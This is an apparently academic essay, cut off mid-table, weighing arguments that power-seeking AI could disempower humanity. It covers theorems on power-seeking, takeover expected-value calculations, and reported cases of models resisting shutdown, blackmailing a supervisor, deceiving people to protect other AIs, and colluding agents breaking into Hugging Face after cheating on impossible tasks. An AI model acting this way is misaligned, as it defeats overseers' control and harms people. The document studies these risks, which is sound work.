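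Humans who are too weak to matter to an AI system aren't safe either, because a system that gains nothing from people has one less reason to avoid harming them. Systems above the middle range have less reason to control humans, but they are better able to deprive humans of land or energy as a side effect. Each argument therefore covers some cases that the other misses. For example, the argument from side effects may still apply to systems that are too strong for the argument from control.

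### Force against trade

Countries sometimes fight over resources, but they more often trade for them, because war is expensive and even the stronger side may lose. An AI system that attacked humans would risk retaliation from people and from any AI systems people still controlled or could ally with. Bales concludes that AI systems might do better by trading.

Some critics also argue that an AI could pursue its own goals within the law. People have different goals, yet most buy their food and houses instead of stealing them. An AI that wanted only paperclips could own a factory and buy steel if the law allowed it to. If it tried to take over the world and failed, it might be deleted and get no more paperclips. Defenders reply that this obedience could be the first stage of a treacherous turn, in which the AI obeys the law only until it can safely stop.

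Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models the choice as a game. The AI does not care about human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. It first chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, humans can accept the theft or spend resources to recover the zinc and punish the AI, for instance by limiting its electricity.

As an invented example, suppose buying is worth 6 to the AI, unpunished theft 10 and punished theft −5. Suppose also that a theft costs humans 4 if they do nothing and 2 if they punish it. Humans will punish it, so the AI does better to buy. If punishing it cost them 5 instead, they would do nothing and the AI would steal.

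Humans might try to punish the AI and fail. If they succeed with probability *p*, theft is worth 10 − 15*p* to the AI, which is more than 6 when *p* is below about 27 per cent. With these numbers, humans could deter theft without being able to punish it every time, but an AI that expected to get away with three thefts out of four would steal.

Thompson then considers a stronger AI. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to another AI's territory, so taking too much would drive them away. If it has no rivals and people can't leave, a patient AI still has reason to let them produce things that it can take later. Suppose people produce 100 units a year. An AI that took everything and left them unable to work would get 100 once, while one that took 40 a year would have 120 by the end of the third year. Even an AI with no long-term interest in humanity might pay people in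 advance, because they could otherwise refuse to produce more than they need to live on. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

This is a good argument against the idea that great strength and bad goals are enough for catastrophe, but a much weaker one against disempowerment. If an AI took 40 per cent of what people made, and they could neither punish it nor leave, they would already have lost their influence over civilisation. Thompson calls such an AI "a rational autocrat", and accepts that human welfare gets worse as the AI gets stronger.

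The protection also depends on the AI gaining more from human work than from replacing it. If the AI could use the same land and materials to produce 150 units a year with machines, it would gain by replacing people. So Thompson's argument is most reassuring about systems that are not far above the middle range.

Trade may not protect human influence, even when both humans and AI systems want to trade. Bales notes that critics have accused both Western financial institutions and China's Belt and Road investment programme of using economic ties to gain power over other countries. AI systems might gain power over humans in a similar way, without using force. Trade could also sometimes make conflict more likely. Bales cites research suggesting that trade between two countries lowers their risk of war, while trade with many partners can raise it, because each country then depends less on any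 one partner. An AI system that could buy what it needed from other AI systems would lose less by attacking humans.

### Broad and narrow goals

A broad goal covers long periods and large scales, and more is always better. Bales gives the example of a trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. A system with a narrow goal, such as giving good advice about one share within the next minute, would have little use for control over the course of civilisation.

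The main reason to expect broad goals is that people have long-term aims and will want AI systems to pursue them. In 2025, Carlsmith gave the examples of helping a company grow over five years and managing someone's retirement savings. Training could also produce broad goals by accident. For instance, a system whose designers only wanted it to be harmless in conversation might come to care about minimising harm in the distant future.

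On the other hand, Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for systems that plan over unlimited periods, and many useful tasks are short. A system with a five-year goal may have time to gain power and do great damage, for example by seizing a company's rivals, but no reason to keep that power afterwards. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith noted that short-sighted systems are more likely to give up power when they have finished with it, which matters because disempowerment has to be permanent.

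Narrow goals don't remove the danger entirely. Bales suggests that if seizing control were very easy, many systems with narrow goals might agree to do it together and use that control to serve all their goals. Many systems might also leave humans with too little even if each took only a little, as a plague of locusts can strip a field though no single locust eats much. And a system with a small task could count as having a broad goal if it cared about tiny increases in its chance of success.

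Bales leaves open whether AI systems will have broad goals. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. But he thinks that if systems are far more capable than humans and pursue broad goals without limit, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect, the case that they would disempower humans is relatively strong.

### Deprivation as a side effect

An AI system could disempower people without controlling or fearing them, simply by taking things they need. Levinstein and Rushing compare this to the way people kill animals by developing land or holding military exercises, without any interest in the animals.

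Gaining resources doesn't always deprive others. A new mining technology can increase the amount of metal available to everyone. But a system may take resources that others already have if theft is easier than production. Even honest buyers compete for things in limited supply, such as good land. Using power can also deprive people, for example if a system changed the environment to suit its machines and made it worse for humans.

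Lawful trade protects people less here than it does against force, because AI systems could outbid people for what they need, as in the absolute form of gradual disempowerment.

The best objection is that most goals don't require nearly everything. A system that needs one data centre can leave people the rest of the world, and a system that needs much more might find it in space. The argument therefore depends heavily on the systems having broad goals, and also on their having too little concern for humans to leave them a reasonable share. Someone who thinks developers will instil even modest concern will reject the second premise, although the result by Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggests that a little concern may not be enough.

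Some conditions matter more than others. Suppose AI systems have gained great power-to, and there is a 50 per cent chance that some of them have broad goals. Suppose also that neither argument works without broad goals, and that with them the argument from control has a 20 per cent chance of working and the argument from side effects has a 40 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, at least one argument works in 52 per cent of the cases with broad goals (1 − 0.8 × 0.6), or 26 per cent of all cases. Proof that trade always beats force would rule out the argument from control and reduce the total from 26 to 20 per cent. Halving the chance of broad goals would instead reduce it from 26 to 13 per cent. With these numbers, people worried about disempowerment would learn more from evidence about AI goals than from evidence about trade.

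### Counting the premises against the drives

The argument from control has six premises and the argument from side effects has five, while the arguments from self-preservation and resource acquisition have seven each. But the first premise of the two shorter arguments, that AI systems seek and gain great power-to, combines four conditions: power must help them, seeking it must be their best choice, they must meet circumstances in which they can act, and people must fail to stop them. Counting these conditions separately brings the totals to nine for control and eight for side effects.

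A difference of one or two means little, so it is more useful to compare what the premises are about:

| Condition in the power arguments | Nearest premise in the drive arguments |
|---|---|
| Humans are useful or threatening | Humans will try to switch the system off |
| Systems are neither too weak nor too strong | The system is able to overcome humans |
| Force beats trade | Subduing humans or taking their resources beats the alternatives |
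| Goals are broad | The threat lasts, or the appetite for resources does not run out |
| Gaining or using power deprives humans | The system wants resources that humans depend on |

Two points have no clear counterpart in the drive arguments. One is that AI systems might want to control people for their labor, which gives the systems a reason to dominate even people who pose no threat. The other is the upper limit on strength. This limit is only implicit in the self-preservation argument, where a system too strong to be at risk of being switched off has no need to defend itself.

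The argument from side effects is almost the same as the resource argument, with "power-to" in place of "resources". It covers slightly more, because a system can also harm people by using what it already has. For example, a system that owned its land and fuel could still poison the water downstream.

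## How strong the premise must be and what the formal results prove

Both of the power arguments above begin with the premise that AI systems seek and gain great power-to. The usual reason for expecting them to seek it is that power is useful, but Thorstad thinks this falls well short of what the conclusion needs. To the two claims he finds in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence, he adds a third that is stronger still:

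1. Usefulness: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Only catastrophic pursuit supports the conclusion that humans will lose their power. Thorstad hopes his employer will pay him every month, so he pursues money, and the pursuit claim is true of him. Far fewer people pursue money at great expense to others, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people would expect to fail and partly because most find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

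Carlsmith's argument may not need catastrophic pursuit in this form, because his premise is about some deployed systems, not a wide range of possible agents. Suppose only 5 per cent of AI designs would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and people deploy 50 of them. If the designs are independent, there is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one is dangerous (1 − 0.95^50). But most of the others would be safe, and people could use them against the dangerous ones. If very few systems seek power to this degree, the argument depends heavily on what one or two systems could do against everyone else.

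### The cheque and the bank

Carlsmith's and Thorstad's examples seem to support opposite conclusions. Carlsmith's is that most people would cross the street for a billion-dollar cheque, and Thorstad's is that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Money is useful in both cases, but only the robbery hurts anyone.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, a later version of his draft paper, Gallow gives an example in which the obstacle is effort. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway.

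| Way of getting money | Cost and risk | Harm to others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the street for a cheque | Tiny | None | Most people would do it |
| Trying to become a billionaire | High | Perhaps none | Gallow wouldn't try |
| Robbing a bank and getting away with it | Low | Serious | Thorstad wouldn't do it |

A very capable AI system might find gaining power as easy as most people find crossing the street. That would deal with Gallow's example but not with Thorstad's, because being good at robbery doesn't make robbery harmless. Carlsmith argues that a strong enough system could choose a method it doesn't mind using. His argument works if the system objects only to violence or deception, since it could then take over peacefully and openly. If it objects to humans losing control, it will object to every method of taking control from them.

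Gallow doubts that the downsides of seeking power would be small for a superintelligence. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides would be small is assuming something about the agent's desires. For example, a system that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to take time away from its calculations to seize resources. This is a good point about downsides such as lost time, but it is less convincing about the risk of failure, because a more capable system is less likely to fail, whatever it wants.

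### How misaligned a system would have to be

One defense of catastrophic pursuit is that people will deploy misaligned systems, and that these systems will seek power at humanity's expense. Thorstad replies that the two steps require different degrees of misalignment. If misalignment means having any undesirable goal, a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. It would be unsurprising if people built such a system, but nobody would expect it to overthrow them.

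He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. A system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or it might give that harm a reasonable weight but value something else so much that it would accept the harm to get it. Suppose a system counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 1,000 and each paperclip as a gain of 1. If taking over would let it make a million more paperclips, the gain would easily outweigh the loss. If it valued no more than 500 paperclips, it could gain at most 500, which is less than the loss.

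People who expect serious misalignment often point out that goals are hard to specify correctly. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once. Another worry is that a system will learn the wrong goal even though its designers rewarded the right behaviour. In one experiment, an agent had learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

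Thorstad accepts that such faults will occur and that people will miss some of them. But he thinks Russell's example depends on a system that interprets its instructions in a very primitive way, and that the experiment with keys used a very simple agent. He expects broadly trained systems to make fewer and smaller mistakes, and cites the moral understanding that language models show in conversation. Such understanding makes crude misunderstandings less likely, but a system can understand why people object to something and still not care. For example, Carlsmith describes a chess program that tries to lose, and making it more intelligent doesn't make it try to win.

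### How strongly AI systems would want power

Svarc's *Defending Alignment* raises a similar objection to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who cite instrumental convergence as one reason to doubt that people will succeed in aligning very powerful AI. Svarc argues that we can't infer from instrumental convergence how much power a system will seek, or what it will give up to get it. As a father, he says, he needs some resources and power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always try to get more. For a system to threaten humanity, seeking power would have to be its best option even when doing so destroyed humanity, and this would have to be true for a wide range of plausible goals.

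Svarc also compares AI systems to countries, which often have conflicting goals but don't inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that countries keep the peace partly by deterrence, which works only if each side can do the other serious damage. Humans might be unable to deter vastly more powerful AI systems.

They accept Svarc's point that AI systems might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. But they think the argument from power-seeking to disempowerment is stronger if it includes how people might treat the systems. People might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better models, take the products of their work, and frustrate most of their goals. A system treated this way would have much more to gain from taking power than one that people treated well.

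Cappelen and colleagues break the chance of catastrophe by this route into three parts: how likely the system is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. With invented probabilities of 80, 30 and 20 per cent, the chance is 4.8 per cent. A low figure is enough for them, because they treat instrumental convergence as only one of several reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed and want it to lower the chance of success by just a few percentage points.

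This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the power argument somewhat less simple. It adds a premise about how people will treat AI systems, and most of the uncertainty is now in the last of the three probabilities. It also depends partly on a specific drive, self-preservation, because a system that expects people to destroy and replace it has a reason to protect itself.

### The theorem on optimal policies

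Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that doesn't depend on intuitions about fathers or bank robbers. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent making one choice after another. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states. In each state it chooses an action, which takes it to another state or leaves it where it is, and the outcome can depend on chance. Each state has a reward, and a discount rate determines how much the agent cares about later rewards compared with earlier ones.

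A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy gets as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues use an optimal policy to represent a highly intelligent agent. They study what optimal policies have in common across many different sets of rewards.

They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there. To calculate it, they find the highest reward the agent could get for each possible set of rewards, then take the average. They leave out the reward for the agent's present state, because it can no longer affect that, and they scale the result so that a long future doesn't make it infinite:

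Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the state, *γ* is the discount rate, *V*\* is the most reward the agent can get from that state onwards, and *R* is the reward for the state itself. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down can only stay shut down, so its power is 1/2, the average of one reward. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. If it can choose from *k* equally accessible states, its power is *k*/(*k* + 1).

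This measure depends on which rewards are likely. If the only reward is for being shut down, shutdown is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues deal with this by rearranging the rewards among the states. Suppose going right gives the agent options that match all those it would have by going left, plus some extra ones. For any set of rewards that makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives a set that makes going right better. So at least as many arrangements favour going right as going left.

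### A case with four outcomes

For example, an agent might have to choose one of four outcomes and remain there forever. It is shut down in one and stays on in the other three. If the rewards are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. There is therefore a three in four chance that the best outcome is one in which the agent stays on.

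The same figure comes from rearranging a fixed set of rewards. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 to the agent and the other outcomes are worth 5, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and an outcome in which the agent stays on gets it in the other 18.

The original theorem showed only that at least half of the arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this to at least three quarters for a toy environment much like the one above. More outcomes can strengthen the tendency. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million sets of rewards would make it best for Pac-Man, the arcade-game character, to die immediately.

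The agent must also care about the future. If it cares only about its next reward, it will move to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward, even if that leaves it with few options.

This model contains no humans. Suppose the three outcomes in which the agent stays on are running an electrical grid, running a library and ruling humanity. The agent avoids shutdown in three cases out of four, but ruling humanity is best in only one, as often as shutdown is. The theorem shows that the agent has a reason to keep its options open, but it provides no particular reason to expect the agent to disempower anyone.

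The missing reason could be that ruling humanity would give the agent more options. If ruling led to nine outcomes and cooperation led to three, one of the nine would be best in 75 per cent of cases (9/12). This assumes that the agent would lose nothing by taking over, would always succeed and would open up more possibilities than it closed. The earlier arguments also relied on these claims about the agent's losses, its strength and human resistance.

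Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad notes that they give no extended argument for this. They also make no claim about when AI systems might plausibly seek power on a large scale.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad's main objection is that resistance to shutdown doesn't show that a system has a goal that would disempower humanity. It helps to explain why people can't stop a system that already has such a goal. In the theorem's sense of power, an agent might seek power to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

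He also thinks the result would be easy to get around. Engineers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls *Dreamland*. The agent could move freely among them but never leave, and in each it would do something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. In the example with four outcomes, replacing shutdown with ten such states would make one of them the best in 10 of 13 cases, or about 77 per cent.

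A defender could reply that an intelligent agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, so adding more of them wouldn't make Dreamland more attractive. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this reply. But if the number of harmless states doesn't matter, it is hard to see why the number of other states should, and that is a problem for the theorem. The defender could say that the outcomes in which an agent stays on differ in ways it would care about. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the agent's goals, which can't be established by counting states.

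Finally, Thorstad argues that we can learn little about what an actual agent will do by counting arrangements. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder, and valuing these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If someone rearranged the four values at random, a crime would have the highest value three times in four, just as staying on does in the shutdown example. But this doesn't mean he could easily have become a criminal. His upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and adding more crimes to the list would hardly change that.

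For the same reason, most arrangements of rewards could favour avoiding shutdown even if training rarely produced a system that resisted it. The objection is weaker if training is an unreliable way to instil goals, because systems might then end up with many different goals. But even an unreliable training process needn't make every arrangement equally likely. The original model doesn't include training, so it can't show which arrangements training would make likely.

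Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. This makes it more relevant to real systems, which are never perfectly optimal. But predicting that a particular system will resist shutdown still requires evidence about which goals its training is likely to produce.

### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that nobody knows what a superintelligent agent would want. He imagines choosing its desires at random, so that no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy them, and asks what the agent would then do. He suspects that a system trained for some task would be more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this aside.

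He proves that, for any two complete plans, the agent is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. He still finds three tendencies, so this result does not rule out instrumental convergence altogether.

The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance if its desires follow a normal distribution. Suppose one action leads to a known outcome and another is a coin toss between two outcomes. The value of the coin toss is the average of two random numbers, and averages tend to be less extreme than single numbers. When there are several actions, the known outcome is therefore more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. In one illustration with three actions, the chances of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

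The agent also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can get either of two prizes, *a* or *b*, but changing its desires would make it choose *a*. It has three possible outcomes: keep its desires and get *a*, keep them and get *b*, or change them and get *a*. If the values of these outcomes are independent random draws from the same distribution, changing its desires has a one-in-three chance of being best. This holds even if the agent cares about having its present desires for their own sake, or wants to be rid of them.

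*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to take the means to one of its current goals. For example, a chess robot that switches to draughts isn't neglecting anything it now wants. A defender of the claim could reply that the robot must choose before it switches, and that if it judges the results by its desires at that time, it will usually have a reason to stay with chess.

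Gallow's third tendency is towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be the one it wants most, there is a four in five chance that it will wait on the first day. This is consistent with his result about complete plans. The plan to take the first prize is as likely to be better than the plan to take the third as it is to be worse, but four of the five plans begin with waiting.

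A reader of Gallow's draft used this distinction to defend one of the drives he rejects. The reader argued that even if any two plans were equally likely to come out ahead, most of the best plans could still begin with improving technology. Gallow replied that more plans might begin this way, but their results would also be harder to predict, which makes an agent less likely to choose them. He didn't know which tendency would be stronger. The reader answered that in a model where all results were predictable, better technology could let the agent make bigger changes later. So the case against this drive depends a good deal on the decision the agent faces.

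A preference for having more choices later isn't the same as self-preservation. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires that chooses one plan and sticks to it will probably play.

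It is also unclear whether getting rid of humans would leave an agent with more choices. Humans might threaten its survival, but dealing with other agents also creates decisions it wouldn't otherwise face. And an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives without being likely. If someone has to name a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either. Gallow concludes that his findings give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

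### When options can't be ranked by power

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the claim that agents will seek power. Like Gallow, he assumes that nobody knows the agent's final goals. He treats every rearrangement of the values of outcomes as equally likely and doesn't rule out any set of values in advance, except that the agent can't be indifferent to everything. He also assumes that the agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected value.

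He understands power as the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are. An agent in a given position can choose among various *lotteries*, each of which gives a probability to every outcome. The wider the range of lotteries available to it, the more power it has. Tarsney makes "wider" precise in four ways and proves a different result for each:

| A position gives more power than another if | What an agent with random goals will do |
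|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and at least one more | Choose it more than half the time |
| It extends the range of lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly choose it |
| It offers all the same lotteries once some outcomes swap names, and at least one more | Choose it at least half the time |
| It extends the range in every direction once some outcomes swap names | Choose it more than half the time |

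These results also cover some of the separate drives. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. If it survived, it could usually get much the same result by doing nothing, and it would have other options too. An agent that gathers free information can always ignore it, so gathering it doesn't reduce the agent's options. Money, energy and computing capacity can extend an agent's range of options in every direction, though Tarsney is more cautious here because assuming that they help with every possible end is an idealisation.

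The results also imply that some agents will take risks to gain power. If a position extends an agent's range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will accept some small chance of a bad outcome to reach it.

Most real choices, however, open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose a group will watch one of four films. One member can either veto a film, leaving the other three equally likely, or choose a favourite, giving it a one-in-two chance and each of the others one in six.

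If she hates one film and likes the other three equally, she should use the veto, which guarantees that she sees a film she likes. Choosing a favourite would leave a one-in-six chance of the film she hates. If she likes only one film, she should choose it as her favourite, because this raises her chance of seeing it from one in three with the veto to one in two. Neither option gives her more power in a way that predicts her choice, so predicting it requires knowing something about her taste in films.

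Tarsney thinks the prediction is much stronger for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could be better for an agent that wants the highest expected value, because it could always choose the outcome it likes most. Absolute power may be impossible, but power close to it would be nearly as attractive. The agent might still not seek such power if it already expected to do very well, or if the drawbacks of seeking it were too great.

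The earlier example, with random rewards between 0 and 1, can also include the risk of failure. Suppose cooperation lets a system choose among three outcomes, the best of which is worth 0.75 on average. A successful takeover lets it choose among nine, the best of which is worth 0.9 on average, and a failed one ends in shutdown, which is worth 0.5 on average. Attempting a takeover is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of success is above 62.5 per cent. But if cooperation would leave the system with only one outcome, worth 0.5 on average, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile. This supports Cappelen and colleagues' point about hostile conditions, since an agent with few good options has less to lose.

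Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may help relatively little in predicting what powerful AI systems will do if they operate in a complicated world with many rivals, where no one can hope for anything like absolute power. He adds that an agent might intrinsically dislike seeking power. If nobody knows anything about its preferences, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so the general tendency to seek it might remain, but developers won't choose a system's preferences at random.

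Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power will also try to disempower others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and no one's power reduces anyone else's. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting their choice only if the others couldn't prevent it. So the step from seeking power to disempowering others depends on whether the agents have conflicting goals and whether they will compromise.

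### Power or a single drive

None of these results establishes catastrophic pursuit without further assumptions about what AI systems will want or be able to do. They also support different things that a system might seek:

| Work | Strongest claim it supports | What an agent tends to seek |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Pursuit, for most arrangements of an optimal agent's rewards | Open options, especially by avoiding shutdown |
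| Gallow | Pursuit, but only as a tendency in some decisions | Its present desires and more choices later |
| Tarsney | Pursuit, where one option clearly gives more power | Power, including survival and information |

Tarsney's work gives the strongest support for replacing the list of drives with power, because one set of proofs covers several of the drives. A defender of the power premise doesn't have to show separately that survival, information and resources are useful. But this saves little work in an argument for disempowerment, because few people doubt that these things are useful. Most of the dispute is about how far a system would go to get them, whether humans would be worse off as a result, and whether they could stop it.

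Gallow's results favour a single drive, the protection of present goals, over a drive for power in any ordinary sense. Turner and colleagues' theorem supports a drive for power as they define it, but it applies most clearly to avoiding shutdown, and an argument from self-preservation could use that result just as well.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about a single drive, resource acquisition, comes closer to proving catastrophic pursuit, but only because it assumes that the agent is indifferent to humans. Tarsney doesn't need that assumption, but his prediction is strongest for agents that could gain nearly absolute power. Such an agent would have the overwhelming advantage that Bostrom's resource argument also requires.

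## What the behaviour of AI systems supports

Experiments and accidents since 2025 provide some evidence about what AI systems want and can do, but people use "power-seeking" for very different kinds of behaviour. Five questions help to sort them:

1. Was the behaviour something the system's designers did not intend?
2. Did it come from the system's objectives, and not from a mistake or a misunderstanding?
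3. Did the system try to gain or keep power?
4. Does a single drive, such as self-preservation, describe the behaviour better than "power" does?
5. Which premise in an argument for disempowerment does it support, if any?

If the first three answers are yes, the behaviour is misaligned power-seeking. For many well-known failures, at least one of those answers is no. In an example Thorstad cites, an agent earned rewards for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants. Nobody intended this, and the fault lay in the objective, but the bucket gave the agent no power.

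### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would set off a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

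He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When Palisade told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Also telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task reduced the figure to 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

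Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models had to both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, and it wasn't clear which mattered more. In a similar test, the researchers told three models that the shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. None of the three resisted, even after a warning that the researchers would wipe the model and replace it with a better one. The models also complied every time the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. A strong general wish to survive should have produced resistance in at least some of these trials.

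Palisade had not claimed that the models had such a wish. Its researchers also thought the models were largely trying to finish the task, so the two groups differ mainly over how reliably clearer instructions remove the behaviour.

A model that resists shutdown in order to finish its task is an example of instrumental convergence, and Omohundro's chess robot resists for the same reason. The tests therefore support the first premise of the self-preservation argument, that staying in operation helps a system achieve its goal, and they show that some models act on this. But the argument also needs the premise that the system has no other aim strong enough to stop it from resisting. GPT-5 and o3 nearly always allowed shutdown when told to, which is evidence against that premise for those models. Grok 4 fits the premise better, though it too gave way when the order was emphatic enough.

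This evidence about obedience is also limited, because nobody can write instructions in advance against every harmful action that might help a system with its task. A model that accepts a shutdown when told to might still do something its users would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. He doubts that they will do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The models Palisade tested weren't doing anything harmful, they faced only one kind of task, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model in thirteen. A catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals that a system might have, unlike answering a few more maths problems.

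The behaviour in these tests was unintended, but the dispute over ambiguity makes it hard to say whether the models' objectives were at fault. If a model believed that the user most wanted the problems finished, it misunderstood its instructions. By staying on, the model did keep a little power, but "self-preservation" describes this more precisely than "power-seeking".

### Models facing replacement

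In 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 a set of fictional emails. The emails revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the system down and that he was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study* reports that Anthropic found similar behaviour across 16 major models from several developers. Anthropic identified two main triggers: a threat to the model's continued operation, and a conflict between the model's assigned goals and a change in the company's strategy.

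Anthropic also tested a version without the conflict over goals, in which the emails said the replacement would have the same goals as the model. Most models still resorted to blackmail. This is hard to explain in purely instrumental terms. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose successor will carry on its work has little reason to avoid being replaced. Some models didn't believe the successor would share their goals, which would give them an instrumental reason to resist replacement. Others reasoned badly or simply asserted that self-preservation mattered.

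Blackmail is clearly unintended, and it is harder to explain as a misreading of instructions than carrying on with a maths test. It is also an attempt at power-over, because the threat was meant to make the supervisor cancel the shutdown. It bears most directly on the self-preservation argument's premise that opposing humans serves the system better than complying. But the models took harmful actions when the scenario made those actions necessary to pursue their goals. Such an experiment can show that models will sometimes choose blackmail when it is the best choice, but not how often it would be the best choice outside the experiment. The target was also a single invented person, and some models may have suspected that the person wasn't real.

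Self-preservation doesn't explain every case of resistance to shutdown. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), researchers at two Californian universities found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro deceived people to stop *other* AI systems from being shut down, without being instructed to. This could count as power-seeking under Carlsmith's definition of power if the other systems would help the model with its goals. Otherwise the model gained nothing, and its behaviour would look more like loyalty.

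### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two outside research groups each published findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The outside account used here is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

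The instructions told each agent to attack a target program through a specific weakness. This was impossible for perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, and many agents given these targets began to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual filters against hacking.

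The figure of 700 in 1,200 is not the rate for agents in general. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, for example, 700 would be 3.5 per cent. But most agents never found the others, and among 533 already active on the shared message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. This fits Carlsmith's reply about the billion-dollar cheque, that opportunity explains much of who seeks power.

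METR had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
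| To help other agents | 21 |

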